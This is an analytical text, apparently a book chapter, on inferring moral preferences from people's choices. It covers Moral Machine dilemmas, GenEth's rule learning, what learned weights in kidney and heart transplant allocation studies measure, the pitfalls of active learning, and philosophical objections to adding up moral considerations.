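A search through millions of answers will always turn up patterns, so the researchers ran preregistered experiments to test three they had found, publishing their predictions before collecting data. They recruited 2,086 people through Mechanical Turk.

One pattern, called criminal dehumanization, appeared after "humans versus animals" was added to the model. The model began to overestimate how often people would save a criminal rather than an animal from being run over, and it needed a separate feature for those dilemmas. In the experiment, people chose between a dog and a human. Depending on where the car was heading and whether the human was crossing legally, they saved a criminal 63 to 78% of the time and an ordinary, old or homeless man 79 to 91% of the time. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Moral Machine visitors had saved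 the criminal in only 37 to 56% of answers, so the experiment confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

Another pattern concerned children who cross illegally. In an additive model, adding a woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman makes no difference, because the two additions cancel out. But adding an adult to each side did change how Moral Machine visitors chose. When the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% saved him over an old man, but only 52% saved the younger side when each side also had an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking traffic rules unless a responsible adult is present.

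The researchers predicted a difference in four comparisons in the new experiment and found it in three. They predicted no difference in eight and found none in seven. However, the percentages in the manuscript's supplementary table contradict this explanation. In the table, 71% saved the younger side with an adult present and 64% without. The text describes the opposite pattern, so somebody may have swapped the column headings. If not, the difference ran in the opposite direction to the one the explanation implies, and the test would still have detected it because it covered both directions.

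The remaining pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal to show whether a pedestrian was breaking the law. If the car was heading for a woman, people saved her in 55% of answers, close to the 50% average of the legal and illegal cases. If it was heading for a man, they saved him in 14% of answers, well below the corresponding average of 25%. People apparently gave the benefit of the doubt to the person they already preferred to save. The same pattern appeared with athletes and large people, and all eight predictions held.

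### Naming the missing feature

The network shows where the simple model fails, but a person still has to identify what the failures have in common. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this manual step connects new features with earlier research and keeps out spurious ones. They cite medical-imaging models that had learned to recognise hospitals as well as diseases.

Naming a feature involves judgement, and the first name may be wrong. "Old versus young" seemed to fit the errors, but the team later had to split it into young versus adult, adult versus old, and young versus old. Someone else looking at the criminals and dogs might have named the feature "punishment" instead of "dehumanization". The accuracy would be identical, because both names could describe the same column of ones and zeros. The researchers considered the punishment interpretation and argued that the criminal's own weight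 already covered it.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used a language model for the manual step. Participants had chosen between fictitious products that four experts had either approved or not. Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments, replaced the neural network. The language model read the choices that the simple model predicted badly and rewrote the simple model's code. After five rounds, the best version had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5, though the average was 80.7. This is encouraging for automation, but the product task had only four features, all given in advance, and the rewriting mostly changed how to combine them, for instance by giving the most reliable expert extra influence. It is harder to recognise that a pregnant woman and a cat differ in a way that the list of characters leaves out.

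### A rule from ethicists' verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) learns rules instead of weights, and people have an even larger role in it because ethicists supply the features as well as the verdicts.

An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions and scores how far each one satisfies or violates each relevant duty. The program uses the differences between the two actions' scores. In one example, a car's computer must decide whether to take over from the driver. If the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, the ethicist says the computer should leave the driver in control, which scores 2 points higher on respecting the driver's autonomy and the same on the other duties. If the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no reason, the ethicist says the computer should take over, which scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on autonomy.

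GenEth starts with a rule that ranks every action above every other. It raises the minimum scores in the rule until the rule no longer favours any action the ethicist rejected, and adds an alternative clause whenever raising them would exclude an action the ethicist preferred. After the two driving cases, the rule ranks one action above another if it is at least 1 point better for staying in lane, or no more than 1 point worse for both staying in lane and autonomy.

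If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature or use a finer scale. A single case can therefore lead to a new feature, even if that feature rarely occurs. A statistical method would treat one odd verdict as noise. GenEth can avoid this because it relies on ethicists agreeing, and Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

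They say they chose rules partly because they had earlier proved that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. Their six driving cases don't demonstrate this, because weights of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm, and 1 for each of the other three duties, reproduce all six verdicts. The rule learned from those cases ranks one action above another if it is better for staying in lane or better for preventing harm. None of the six cases set these two duties against each other, so when a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the rule ranks each option, staying or leaving, above the other.

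To evaluate GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions in four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers matched the program's. But 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with the program on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%.

### From informative to morally important

A feature can predict people's judgments well without being one they consider important. Informativeness measures how well the feature predicts judgments in a particular dataset, whereas moral relevance concerns whether the feature ought to count, or whether people think it ought to. Inferring moral relevance from informativeness requires three further assumptions: that the feature's score reflects how people judge rather than which cases happen to be in the dataset, that people respond to the feature itself rather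 than to something that accompanies it, and that they would accept it as a reason.

The mix of cases alone can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, people judge 500 of the 1,000 cases of harm wrong. If the person affected had not consented in 10 of the 1,000, and people judge all 10 wrong, the other 990 split into 490 wrong and 500 right. The entropy is 0 for the 10 cases and 0.9999 bits for the 990, which gives a weighted average of 0.990. Consent therefore carries about 0.010 bits. Whether the victim is a stranger carries 0.029 bits and ranks well above consent, although it only moves verdicts from 40% to 60% wrong. Lack of consent settled the verdict every time, but consent scores low because cases without it are rare.

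In the extreme case, a feature never varies. Every patient in the kidney studies needs a kidney, so need has zero mutual information with people's choices and no algorithm could select it, even though need is clearly relevant to who gets a kidney.

A feature can drop out because the attribute it describes has a large effect. When Agrawal and colleagues ran their backward elimination, it removed the separate value for a criminal because the weight was too close to zero. A weight near zero means that adding a criminal to one side made people no more likely to save that side. Adding an ordinary man was worth 0.692, so in this model being a criminal removes nearly all of a person's value.

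The assumption that people respond to the feature itself fails when the feature is a proxy for another. For the farmer who shoots a stranger at night, the COMETH system of Morlat and colleagues used "rural barn" as one of its features. Suppose half the shootings in a set are in self-defence, people support exactly those, and a barn appears in 90% of the self-defence cases and 10% of the others. "Barn" then carries 0.53 bits of information about people's verdicts, about eighteen times as much as the stranger feature, though no one's verdict depends on barns. If self-defence is also on the list, it carries a full bit, and a stepwise search will pick it and find that the barn adds nothing. If self-defence is missing, the search will pick the barn.

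Finally, people may respond to a feature and still reject it as a reason. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Moral Machine answers and reached 77% accuracy. They then generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how the presence of each character changed the model's probability of saving a side. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. These figures describe the model, but it presumably learned them from people's choices. Many of those people might be appalled by a policy that gave homeless people lower priority. Goel and colleagues call such effects biases and suggest ways to remove them from the network. Removing them would probably make the model less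 accurate on Moral Machine answers, so accuracy can't be the reason to remove them.

### Where selection works

None of this is a serious objection if the goal is prediction. A model that forecasts verdicts on a similar mix of cases should favour features that come up often. In the 1,000-case example, a model that uses only consent gets 510 verdicts right, and one that uses only whether the victim is a stranger gets 600. Dropping features that carry little information also reduces overfitting, which matters when a participant has answered only 60 questions. A proxy is good enough too, as long as it continues to occur with what people care about.

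Better-designed cases can also fix some of the failures. If half of the 1,000 cases lacked consent, and people judged each kind of case as before, consent would carry about 0.32 bits instead of 0.010, far above the stranger feature's 0.029. If researchers put barns in half of the self-defence cases and half of the others, the barn's score would fall to zero. Need would get a score if some patients needed a kidney more urgently than others. In the experiments on criminals and dogs, the researchers likewise varied the type of human separately from the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

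Balancing the cases has a drawback, because the resulting ranking no longer shows which features predict best in ordinary cases, where lack of consent may really be rare. Balancing also doesn't help with features that people reject. A careful experiment could measure exactly how much being homeless lowers someone's chance of rescue, but researchers would have to ask participants whether they think it should.

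## What a learned weight measures

A learned weight measures how far a feature shifts the odds of a choice, over the range of values that researchers tested and given the other features in the model. This is narrower than how much people care about the feature, though the two are easy to confuse. The difference is clearest in a study with few enough weights to check by hand.

### Eight patients and their scores

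In the second stage of *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 289 people recruited through Mechanical Turk chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and past skin cancer (yes or no). These traits combine to give eight possible patients, and so 28 pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs in random order, for a total of 8,092 choices.

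The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p_i and sets

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so the researchers set the most popular patient's score to 1. That patient was 30, rarely drank and had never had cancer. A patient with a score of 0.25 would lose to this one 80% of the time, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

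The direct method estimates a separate score for each of the eight patients. The attribute-based method estimates a score for each attribute, then multiplies the scores of a patient's attributes to get the patient's score. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132, and past cancer by 0.291. A 70-year-old heavy drinker without cancer therefore scores 0.089 × 0.132, or about 0.012.

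Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the three scores are −2.42, −2.03 and −1.23, and they are the same kind of weights as those in the logistic formula for two patients and one kidney. The 70-year-old heavy drinker's total is −4.45, which matches the logarithm of 0.012 apart from rounding.

| Patient | Direct score | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1 | 1 |
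| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects an apparent misprint in the preprint, based only on arithmetic. The preprint lists the patients in order of popularity, but its attribute-based scores seem to be in order of patient ID. As printed, the 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer scores 0.089, but multiplying the printed scores for drinking and cancer gives 0.038. The printed column would also make cancer count for more than drinking, while the researchers observe the opposite. If the scores are read in order of patient ID, all four products match the listed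 scores almost exactly, and both methods rank the eight patients identically.

With the scores in that order, the two methods give very similar predictions. Among the 28 pairs, they differ most on the choice between a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer. The direct scores give the older patient a 66% chance of being chosen, and the attribute-based scores give 70%. Three weights therefore do almost as well here as seven separate scores, although adding up moral considerations may not work as well elsewhere.

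### Odds and importance

The most popular patient's score is more than four times the second patient's, which means that people chose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. The researchers warn that it doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. The most popular patient's score is about 360 times the least popular patient's, because almost nobody chose the latter. The ratio between two patients' scores would be just as extreme if everyone agreed about which one came first but thought the difference between them was slight.

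A weight fitted to many people's answers also mixes agreement between people with consistency within each person. With a weight of −2.42 for age, the model predicts that 92% of choices will favour a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 70-year-old. This could mean that every participant picks the younger patient 92% of the time, or that 92% of participants always pick the younger patient and 8% always pick the older one. The prediction for this pair is the same, but only the second group contains a minority with a settled objection to favouring the young.

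Even one person's weights depend partly on how consistently that person answers. In the logistic model, doubling the random noise in someone's decisions halves all their weights. A distracted participant who cared about each attribute as much as the group does, but answered with twice the noise, would have weights of about −1.21 for age, −1.01 for drinking and −0.62 for cancer, half the group's. The ratios between the weights would stay the same, so ratios are safer to compare across people and studies than the weights themselves.

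### Units and ranges

The age weight of −2.42 is for a difference of 40 years. If each year counts equally, that is −0.06 per year, or −0.6 per decade. The weight for drinking comes to about −0.41 per additional daily drink. The rescaled weights describe the same choices as the originals, so the small weight per year doesn't show that age is unimportant.

Converting the weights into exchange rates avoids the problem of units. On these figures, one more drink a day counts against a patient about as much as being seven years older, and past skin cancer about as much as being 20 years older. Measuring age in months would not change either comparison.

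Ranking the attributes by weight is riskier, because the ranking depends on which values the researchers chose to compare. If they had compared patients aged 30 and 50, and the effect of age is linear, its weight would have been −1.21, slightly smaller in magnitude than cancer's −1.23. Age would have fallen from first place to last even though the participants' preferences were the same. The researchers could also have moved drinking to last place by testing two drinks a day instead of five.

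| Values tested | Age | Drinking | Past cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 70 years old, up to five drinks a day (the actual study) | −2.42 | −2.03 | −1.23 |
| 30 or 50 years old, up to five drinks a day | −1.21 | −2.03 | −1.23 |
| 30 or 70 years old, up to two drinks a day | −2.42 | −0.80 | −1.23 |

The last two rows assume linear effects, which a study with two values per attribute can't test. Participants might see little difference between 30 and 50 but a large one between 50 and 70, which would make the weight for the shorter gap even smaller. Past cancer has no obvious scale. The researchers note that their comparison of drinking and skin cancer in remission might not hold for other attributes of the same kind, such as drinking soda or a cancer that is not in remission.

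A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting, so that every weight refers to a typical difference between cases. This makes the weights comparable within one dataset, but their ranking still depends on how much each feature varies in that dataset. Researchers set that variation in an experiment when they choose which cases to show people, while in hospital records it would depend on which patients need a kidney.

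### When many sets of weights fit

Every combination of the three attributes appeared equally often, so each attribute varied independently of the other two, which lets the fitting procedure separate their effects. Features rarely vary this independently in records of real patients, and when two of them vary together, many different sets of weights can fit the same choices.

In an extreme case, every 70-year-old would gain 20 fewer years from a transplant than every 30-year-old, and people's choices would shift by −2.42 between the two. All the sets of weights below produce this total shift.

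| Weight for being 70 | Weight for each decade of life gained | Total for the older patient |
|---|---|---|
| −2.42 | 0 | −2.42 |
| −1.21 | 0.605 | −2.42 |
| 0 | 1.21 | −2.42 |
| 1.00 | 1.71 | −2.42 |

The first row describes people who favour the young for their youth, and the third describes people who care only about years of life. The last row describes people who would even favour an older patient over a younger one who would gain the same number of years. No amount of such data can distinguish these groups, because age and years gained always vary together in it.

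The data can barely separate the two features when their correlation is 0.95, as in the lasso example. In a linear regression, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, so researchers would need roughly ten times as many answers to estimate the weights as precisely.

Varying the features independently in an experiment removes the correlation between them, but participants may still infer one feature from another. The descriptions in the kidney study gave a patient's age without saying how many years the transplant would add. Many participants could have assumed that a 30-year-old would gain more years, and chosen the younger patient for that reason. The weight of −2.42 would then combine a concern for youth with a concern for life gained, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

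### Weights and Shapley values

People who want to know which features matter in a model often look at Shapley values instead of weights. The method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. To explain a prediction, it starts from the model's average output, adds the case's features one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes across every possible order.

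For an additive model with independent features, the answer is simple. The Shapley value of feature j for a particular patient is

w_j × (patient's value − average value)

A weight measures how a patient's total changes when a feature changes. It differs from the feature's Shapley value, which measures how far the feature moves one patient's total from the average and so also depends on the other patients in the dataset.

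In a dataset where half the patients are 70, being 70 contributes −1.21 to a patient's total and being 30 contributes +1.21. The usual measure of a feature's overall importance is the average size of these contributions, which is 1.21 for age. If half the patients drink heavily and half have had cancer, the same calculation gives 1.01 for drinking and 0.62 for cancer. If only one patient in ten is 70, the overall importance of age drops to 0.44, below both the others, although the model and its weights are unchanged.

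Shapley values don't resolve the ambiguity between correlated features either. If a model puts all its weight on age and none on life gained, one common version of the method gives life gained no credit, because changing it alone would not affect the output. Another version gives it some credit, because life gained helps predict the patient's age and therefore the output. Both versions describe the model legitimately, but neither shows which feature people had in mind.

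### When the exact weights hardly matter

Uncertain weights would be a serious problem if small changes in them altered who received a kidney. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* tested this in a simulated kidney exchange. The algorithm first found the largest number of transplants possible each day, then used the patients' scores only to choose among sets of swaps that reached this number.

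The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. All eight kinds of patient found matches at about the same rate without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, the most popular kind found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB.

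The researchers then replaced the scores with numbers that kept only the ranking, from 1 for the most popular kind of patient and 0.999 for the next down to 0.993. The algorithm matched almost the same proportion of each kind of patient as before. The team summed up the result as "Order matters; differences don't" on a poster about *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

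This makes sense if most ties came down to which of two patients would get the last available place, since the ranking alone decides that. The size of the scores can matter when a tie involves more people. Suppose one set of swaps would help one patient of the most popular kind and one of the least popular, while another would help two 30-year-olds who rarely drink but have had cancer. The first set wins under the original scores, with a total of 1.003 against 0.473, but the second wins under the replacement numbers, with 1.998 against 1.993. Such cases must have been rare, or must have balanced out, because they had little effect on the overall proportions.

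The result also depends on using the scores only to break ties. If the exchange had maximised the total score instead, one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks would have outweighed seven patients, one from each of the other kinds, whose scores add up to 0.48. With the replacement numbers, the seven would have outscored that patient by 6.97 to 1. The researchers ruled out using the scores this way because they had never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients.

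Psychologists had found a similar insensitivity to weights long before. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades from a handful of measures. If people chose sensible measures and knew whether each should raise or lower the prediction, they could put the measures on a common scale and weight them equally. Equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as fitted weights, and better than expert judges. They also avoid the overfitting that can occur when weights are fitted to a small sample.

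Equal weights also do well in the kidney study. A model with equal weights counts each patient's drawbacks (being 70, heavy drinking, past cancer) and picks the patient with fewer. It agrees with the fitted scores on 22 of the 28 pairs and ties on the other six. If a coin toss settled the ties, a calculation from the direct scores suggests the model would match about 81% of participants' choices. Always picking the patient with the higher direct score would match about 85%.

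This is reassuring for someone building a system, because weights from a noisy sample or a slightly arbitrary penalty will usually lead to much the same decisions. But it is also a reason to be cautious about reading people's priorities from the weights. The six ties are exactly the pairs that compare one drawback with one other, such as age with drinking. A model that gives every drawback the same weight gets those pairs right only by chance, yet it loses just four percentage points of accuracy.

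### Weights on outcomes instead of patients

In the kidney studies, the weights apply to attributes of individual patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that this confuses means with ends. Someone who prefers a 30-year-old because young patients gain more years of life is using age as a means, and might be wrong about how well age predicts that gain. They think people should say what they want a transplant system to achieve, and a computer should work out which patients to choose.

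This issue arises in current American transplant policy. The system for lungs ranks patients by a weighted sum of attributes, and officials are considering the same approach for hearts. To help set the weights, the organisers showed people pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and asked which was more important, all else being equal. That question has no definite answer unless people know how large the difference in distance is, because ten extra miles would deserve a very different weight from a thousand.

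Zilberstein and colleagues instead showed people two hypothetical heart transplant systems, each described by six outcomes. Participants chose the better system or said it was too close to call. The researchers scaled each outcome so that the worst value in its range was 0 and the best was 1, then fitted a set of weights adding up to 1 for each participant.

| Outcome | Range | Average weight | Standard deviation |
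|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival among patients still waiting | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
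| Miles each heart travels (fewer is better) | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make a compatible heart hard to find. The average weight for this group is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some participants gave it far more weight than others did.

Weights still depend on range when they apply to outcomes instead of patients. The weight of 0.37 on years of life is for a difference of 17 years per heart. One additional year counts about as much as four percentage points of survival on the waiting list. If the researchers had used half that range for years of life, the same preferences would have given it a weight of about 0.23 and survival 0.34, so survival would have ranked first.

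### Finding the weights in 40 questions

Each answer in such a study rules out some weights. Suppose there are only two outcomes, with weights w and 1 − w. System A is better on the first by 0.2 of that outcome's range, and system B is better on the second by 0.1. Someone who chooses A must have 0.2w > 0.1(1 − w), so w is more than a third. If the same person chooses B when A's advantage is 0.1 and B's is 0.2, w must also be less than two thirds. Any w between a third and two thirds fits both answers, so more questions are needed to narrow it down.

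Zilberstein and colleagues narrow the set of possible weights in two phases. In the first, the algorithm tracks all the weights consistent with the answers so far and finds a central point among them. It then constructs two systems that a person with those central weights would find equally good. The two differ in the direction where the remaining uncertainty seems greatest, so either answer should rule out a large share of the possible weights. This phase makes quick progress at first but can stall before the weights are precise.

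The second phase begins after at most 30 questions, unless the weights are already precise enough. It starts with a list of millions of candidate sets of weights, spaced closely enough that one must be near the person's own. The answers from the first phase have already eliminated many of them. The algorithm takes a small sample of the rest, ranks the sample using the person's answers to more questions, and discards every candidate that can't beat the current best under any weights that fit the answers. It repeats this until few candidates remain. If the person uses a weighted sum and answers without error, the procedure is guaranteed to come within a chosen distance of the true weights.

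The 26 real participants needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. All were recruited through academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The weights therefore come from a small, highly educated and unusually patient group, and are weak evidence of human values in general.

Each participant then answered ten random questions as a test. The fitted weights correctly predicted the participant's answer 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". Most errors were on close calls. When the researchers forgave errors where the fitted weights separated the two systems by 0.1 or less, agreement rose to 91.2%.

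The researchers also checked whether a weighted sum was too simple. Half of the participants had explained some of their choices in words, and three language models predicted those participants' test answers from their earlier answers and explanations. The models' best accuracy was 73.1% with that information alone and 79.2% when they also received the fitted weights and the weighted sum's prediction. The weighted sum alone reached 82.3%.

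The language models found nothing that improved on the weighted sum, but the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of 130 answers, too few to show that the weighted sum is better. The comparison may also slightly favour the weighted sum, because the algorithm chose the earlier questions to determine a set of weights, and such questions may not be good at revealing thresholds or exceptions. There is also a practical reason to use a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's preferences could take any form in which better outcomes are never worse overall, the number of questions needed to find the best system could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

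### From weights to a policy

A computer program used records from January to March 2019 to learn a policy for assigning hearts, with the average weights as its goal. The researchers tested the policy in a simulation of April to December of that year. They compared it with the current American policy, with a greedy policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation possible in perfect hindsight.

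| | Current policy | Greedy policy | Learned policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival while waiting | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
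| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted total | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight total | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row is the competitive ratio, a policy's weighted total divided by the total that hindsight would allow. This ratio depends on where the researchers put zero on each scale, so the current policy's 0.66 doesn't necessarily mean it achieves two thirds of what is possible. Adding the same amount to every policy's total would change every ratio except hindsight's own, but it wouldn't change anyone's preferences or the differences between totals. Measured by those differences, the learned policy closes about 84% of the gap between the current policy and hindsight, and the greedy policy closes 77%.

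Years of life, one of the six outcomes, account for about nine tenths of the learned policy's improvement on the current one, and the greedy policy achieves most of that improvement without using the other five weights. Giving all six outcomes equal weight would rank the four policies in the same order, as Dawes might have expected. The learned weights did lead to more transplants for disadvantaged patients than under the greedy policy, with almost no loss in years of life. But the main result is weak evidence that 0.37 or 0.10 is the right weight.

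The years of life are predictions from a statistical model. The greedy policy picks patients by these predictions, and the simulation apparently also uses them to score every policy. If so, overestimating a patient's benefit makes a policy that seeks years of life look better than it is. This could explain part of the jump from 4.53 years to about 10.

Whether weights should go on outcomes depends on why people care about a patient's attributes. If they care about age only because it predicts years of life, weights on outcomes are better, since a computer can look for more effective ways to save those years. But some people think a heavy drinker has a weaker claim than someone who never drank, whatever the effect on survival, and others think it unfair to pass over the person who has waited longest. None of the six outcomes includes who was passed over or why, so participants with either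 view could not express it. The earlier kidney studies could give drinking and waiting time a weight.

### What automatic questioning assumes

Active learning chooses each question based on the participant's earlier answers. It can save participants a lot of time, but it relies on the algorithm's current estimate of their preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, identify three assumptions behind it: people's preferences stay the same during questioning, the model is of the right kind, and the answers aren't too noisy. They violated each assumption in simulations and compared two active methods with asking about random pairs.

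The simulated people considered between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One active method selected the pair closest to the boundary between the model's predicted choices. The other, a Bayesian method, kept a range of plausible models and selected pairs whose answers would reveal the most about which model was right. Both learned faster than random questioning as long as preferences did not change.

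Some simulated people began by weighing every feature and later used only their most important one. How well the active methods handled this change depended on the number of features and the timing. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning again within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Their earlier questions had refined an estimate of preferences the person no longer had.

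The two active methods also lost much of their advantage when the model was the wrong kind. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed if-then rules, let one feature affect the importance of another, or relied on features missing from the model. Small departures from the model did little harm. Larger ones made both methods less accurate and hardly better than random questioning, because the algorithm was choosing questions to estimate the weights of a model that couldn't describe the person.

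The source of the noise mattered more than the amount. If people had fixed weights but made mistakes when two options were close, the Bayesian method beat random questioning even with a lot of noise. If the weights varied from question to question, the active methods had almost no advantage at any level of noise.

It is hard to tell which kind of noise real people have. Keswani and colleagues point out that many participants' fitted weights varied considerably between sessions in the ten-session kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, and they interpret this as a change in preferences. Some of the variation must be estimation error, but the real participants' models differed more than those fitted to a fixed rule, so unstable weights remain a plausible explanation for part of it.

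Designers can adapt to these problems, for example by ignoring the first few answers, giving recent answers more influence or allowing for combinations of features. Most of these remedies require knowing in advance what is likely to go wrong. The heart study allowed for a small error in each answer during its first phase, but otherwise treated every answer as permanent. If a participant would have taken back their third answer after giving their thirtieth, the algorithm may already have ruled out the weights they would give on reflection.

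The ten random questions at the end of the heart study offer a partial check on the fitted weights, because the algorithm did not choose them based on earlier answers. The weights wrongly predicted the answers to about a quarter of them. Careless answers, a change of mind or a consideration missing from the six outcomes could each cause these errors, and ten questions per person are too few to identify the cause.

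## Whether moral considerations can be added up

An additive model assumes that a feature contributes the same amount in every case. If one child adds 0.7 to a patient's total, it adds 0.7 whether the patient is 30 or 70, and whether or not the patient drinks. In general, the total is

S(patient) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + ... + h_d(x_d)

where x₁ is the patient's value on the first feature and the function h₁ turns that value into points. The weighted sums in the kidney studies are a special case in which the points are a weight times the value, so a second child adds as much as the first. An additive model doesn't have to be linear in this way. It could give one point for having any children and nothing more for a second child. But the points for children can't depend on anything else about the patient.

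A feature contributes a fixed number of points, but the resulting change in a patient's chance of being chosen depends on what that chance was before. Adding 0.7 to a patient's total raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 95% chance to only 97%. A feature may therefore contribute the same amount in two cases even if it shifts people's choices less in one of them.

### Kagan on the additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. In a famous pair by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones has the same plan, but finds his cousin already drowning and simply watches. Rachels argued as follows:

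1. If the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike.
2. Smith's case and Jones's case are otherwise alike.
3. Smith and Jones behaved equally badly.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan objected to the first premise. The premise would be true if each factor contributed separately and the moral status of an act were the sum of these contributions. But Rachels's argument gives no reason to believe that, and if factors combine in some other way, a factor can matter in one pair of cases and not in another. The objection also applies to philosophers who use a different pair to show that killing is worse, since their pair might show only that it is worse in those cases.

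Self-defence is a difficult case for the view that moral considerations can be added up. Pushing someone into a pit is normally worse than failing to warn them about it. If the person is trying to murder you and the pit is the only thing that will stop them, the difference seems to disappear. Suppose that pushing scores −10 and failing to warn scores −4. If self-defence adds 10 points, the scores become 0 and 6, and the gap is still 6. If self-defence multiplies each score by zero, both become 0 and there is no gap.

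A defender of adding can reply that 0 and 6 are both high enough to make an act permissible, so a yes-or-no verdict would not show the difference between them. Settling this would require asking whether pushing is even slightly harder to justify than failing to warn.

Some multiplicative models can be rewritten as additive ones. In the kidney study with eight patients, the attribute scores multiplied, and taking logarithms turned the product into a sum. The self-defence example can't be converted this way because it includes a zero, which has no logarithm.

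### Dancy's holism about reasons

Kagan's argument does not rule out a more complicated formula for combining the factors. Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), doubted that morality needs any formula.

Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy uses the term "holism" for the view that the same fact can support opposite conclusions in different contexts.

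His next premise is that reasons for action work in the same way. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it. But if the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason to give it back to the friend, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. If he is right, no feature is guaranteed to contribute a fixed amount, or even to count in the same direction every time. He concludes that good moral judgement doesn't depend on having principles about what each feature always contributes.

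One reply is to use a finer feature. "Borrowed from a friend" doesn't always count, but perhaps "borrowed from its rightful owner" does. Dancy answers that the reason for returning the book is still just that someone borrowed it. The friend's ownership is a condition that allows this reason to operate, and there may be no end to such conditions. A person building a model needn't care which part of the description is the reason. But finer features occur less often, so there is less data on each.

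Another reply is to add an interaction term, which applies only when two features occur together:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

If x₁ is 1 when the friend lent the book and x₂ is 1 when the friend had stolen it, weights of 1 on x₁, 0 on x₂ and −1 on their product x₁x₂ make the reason to return it disappear. The formula is still a sum, but w₁ alone no longer measures how much borrowing counts. Including interactions also quickly increases the number of weights. The first kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues used four features, each with three possible values. For these, a linear model has 4 weights, and an additive model with separate points for each value has 8. Including every two-way interaction takes 32, and a separate score for every possible patient takes 80. Each participant gave at most 600 answers.

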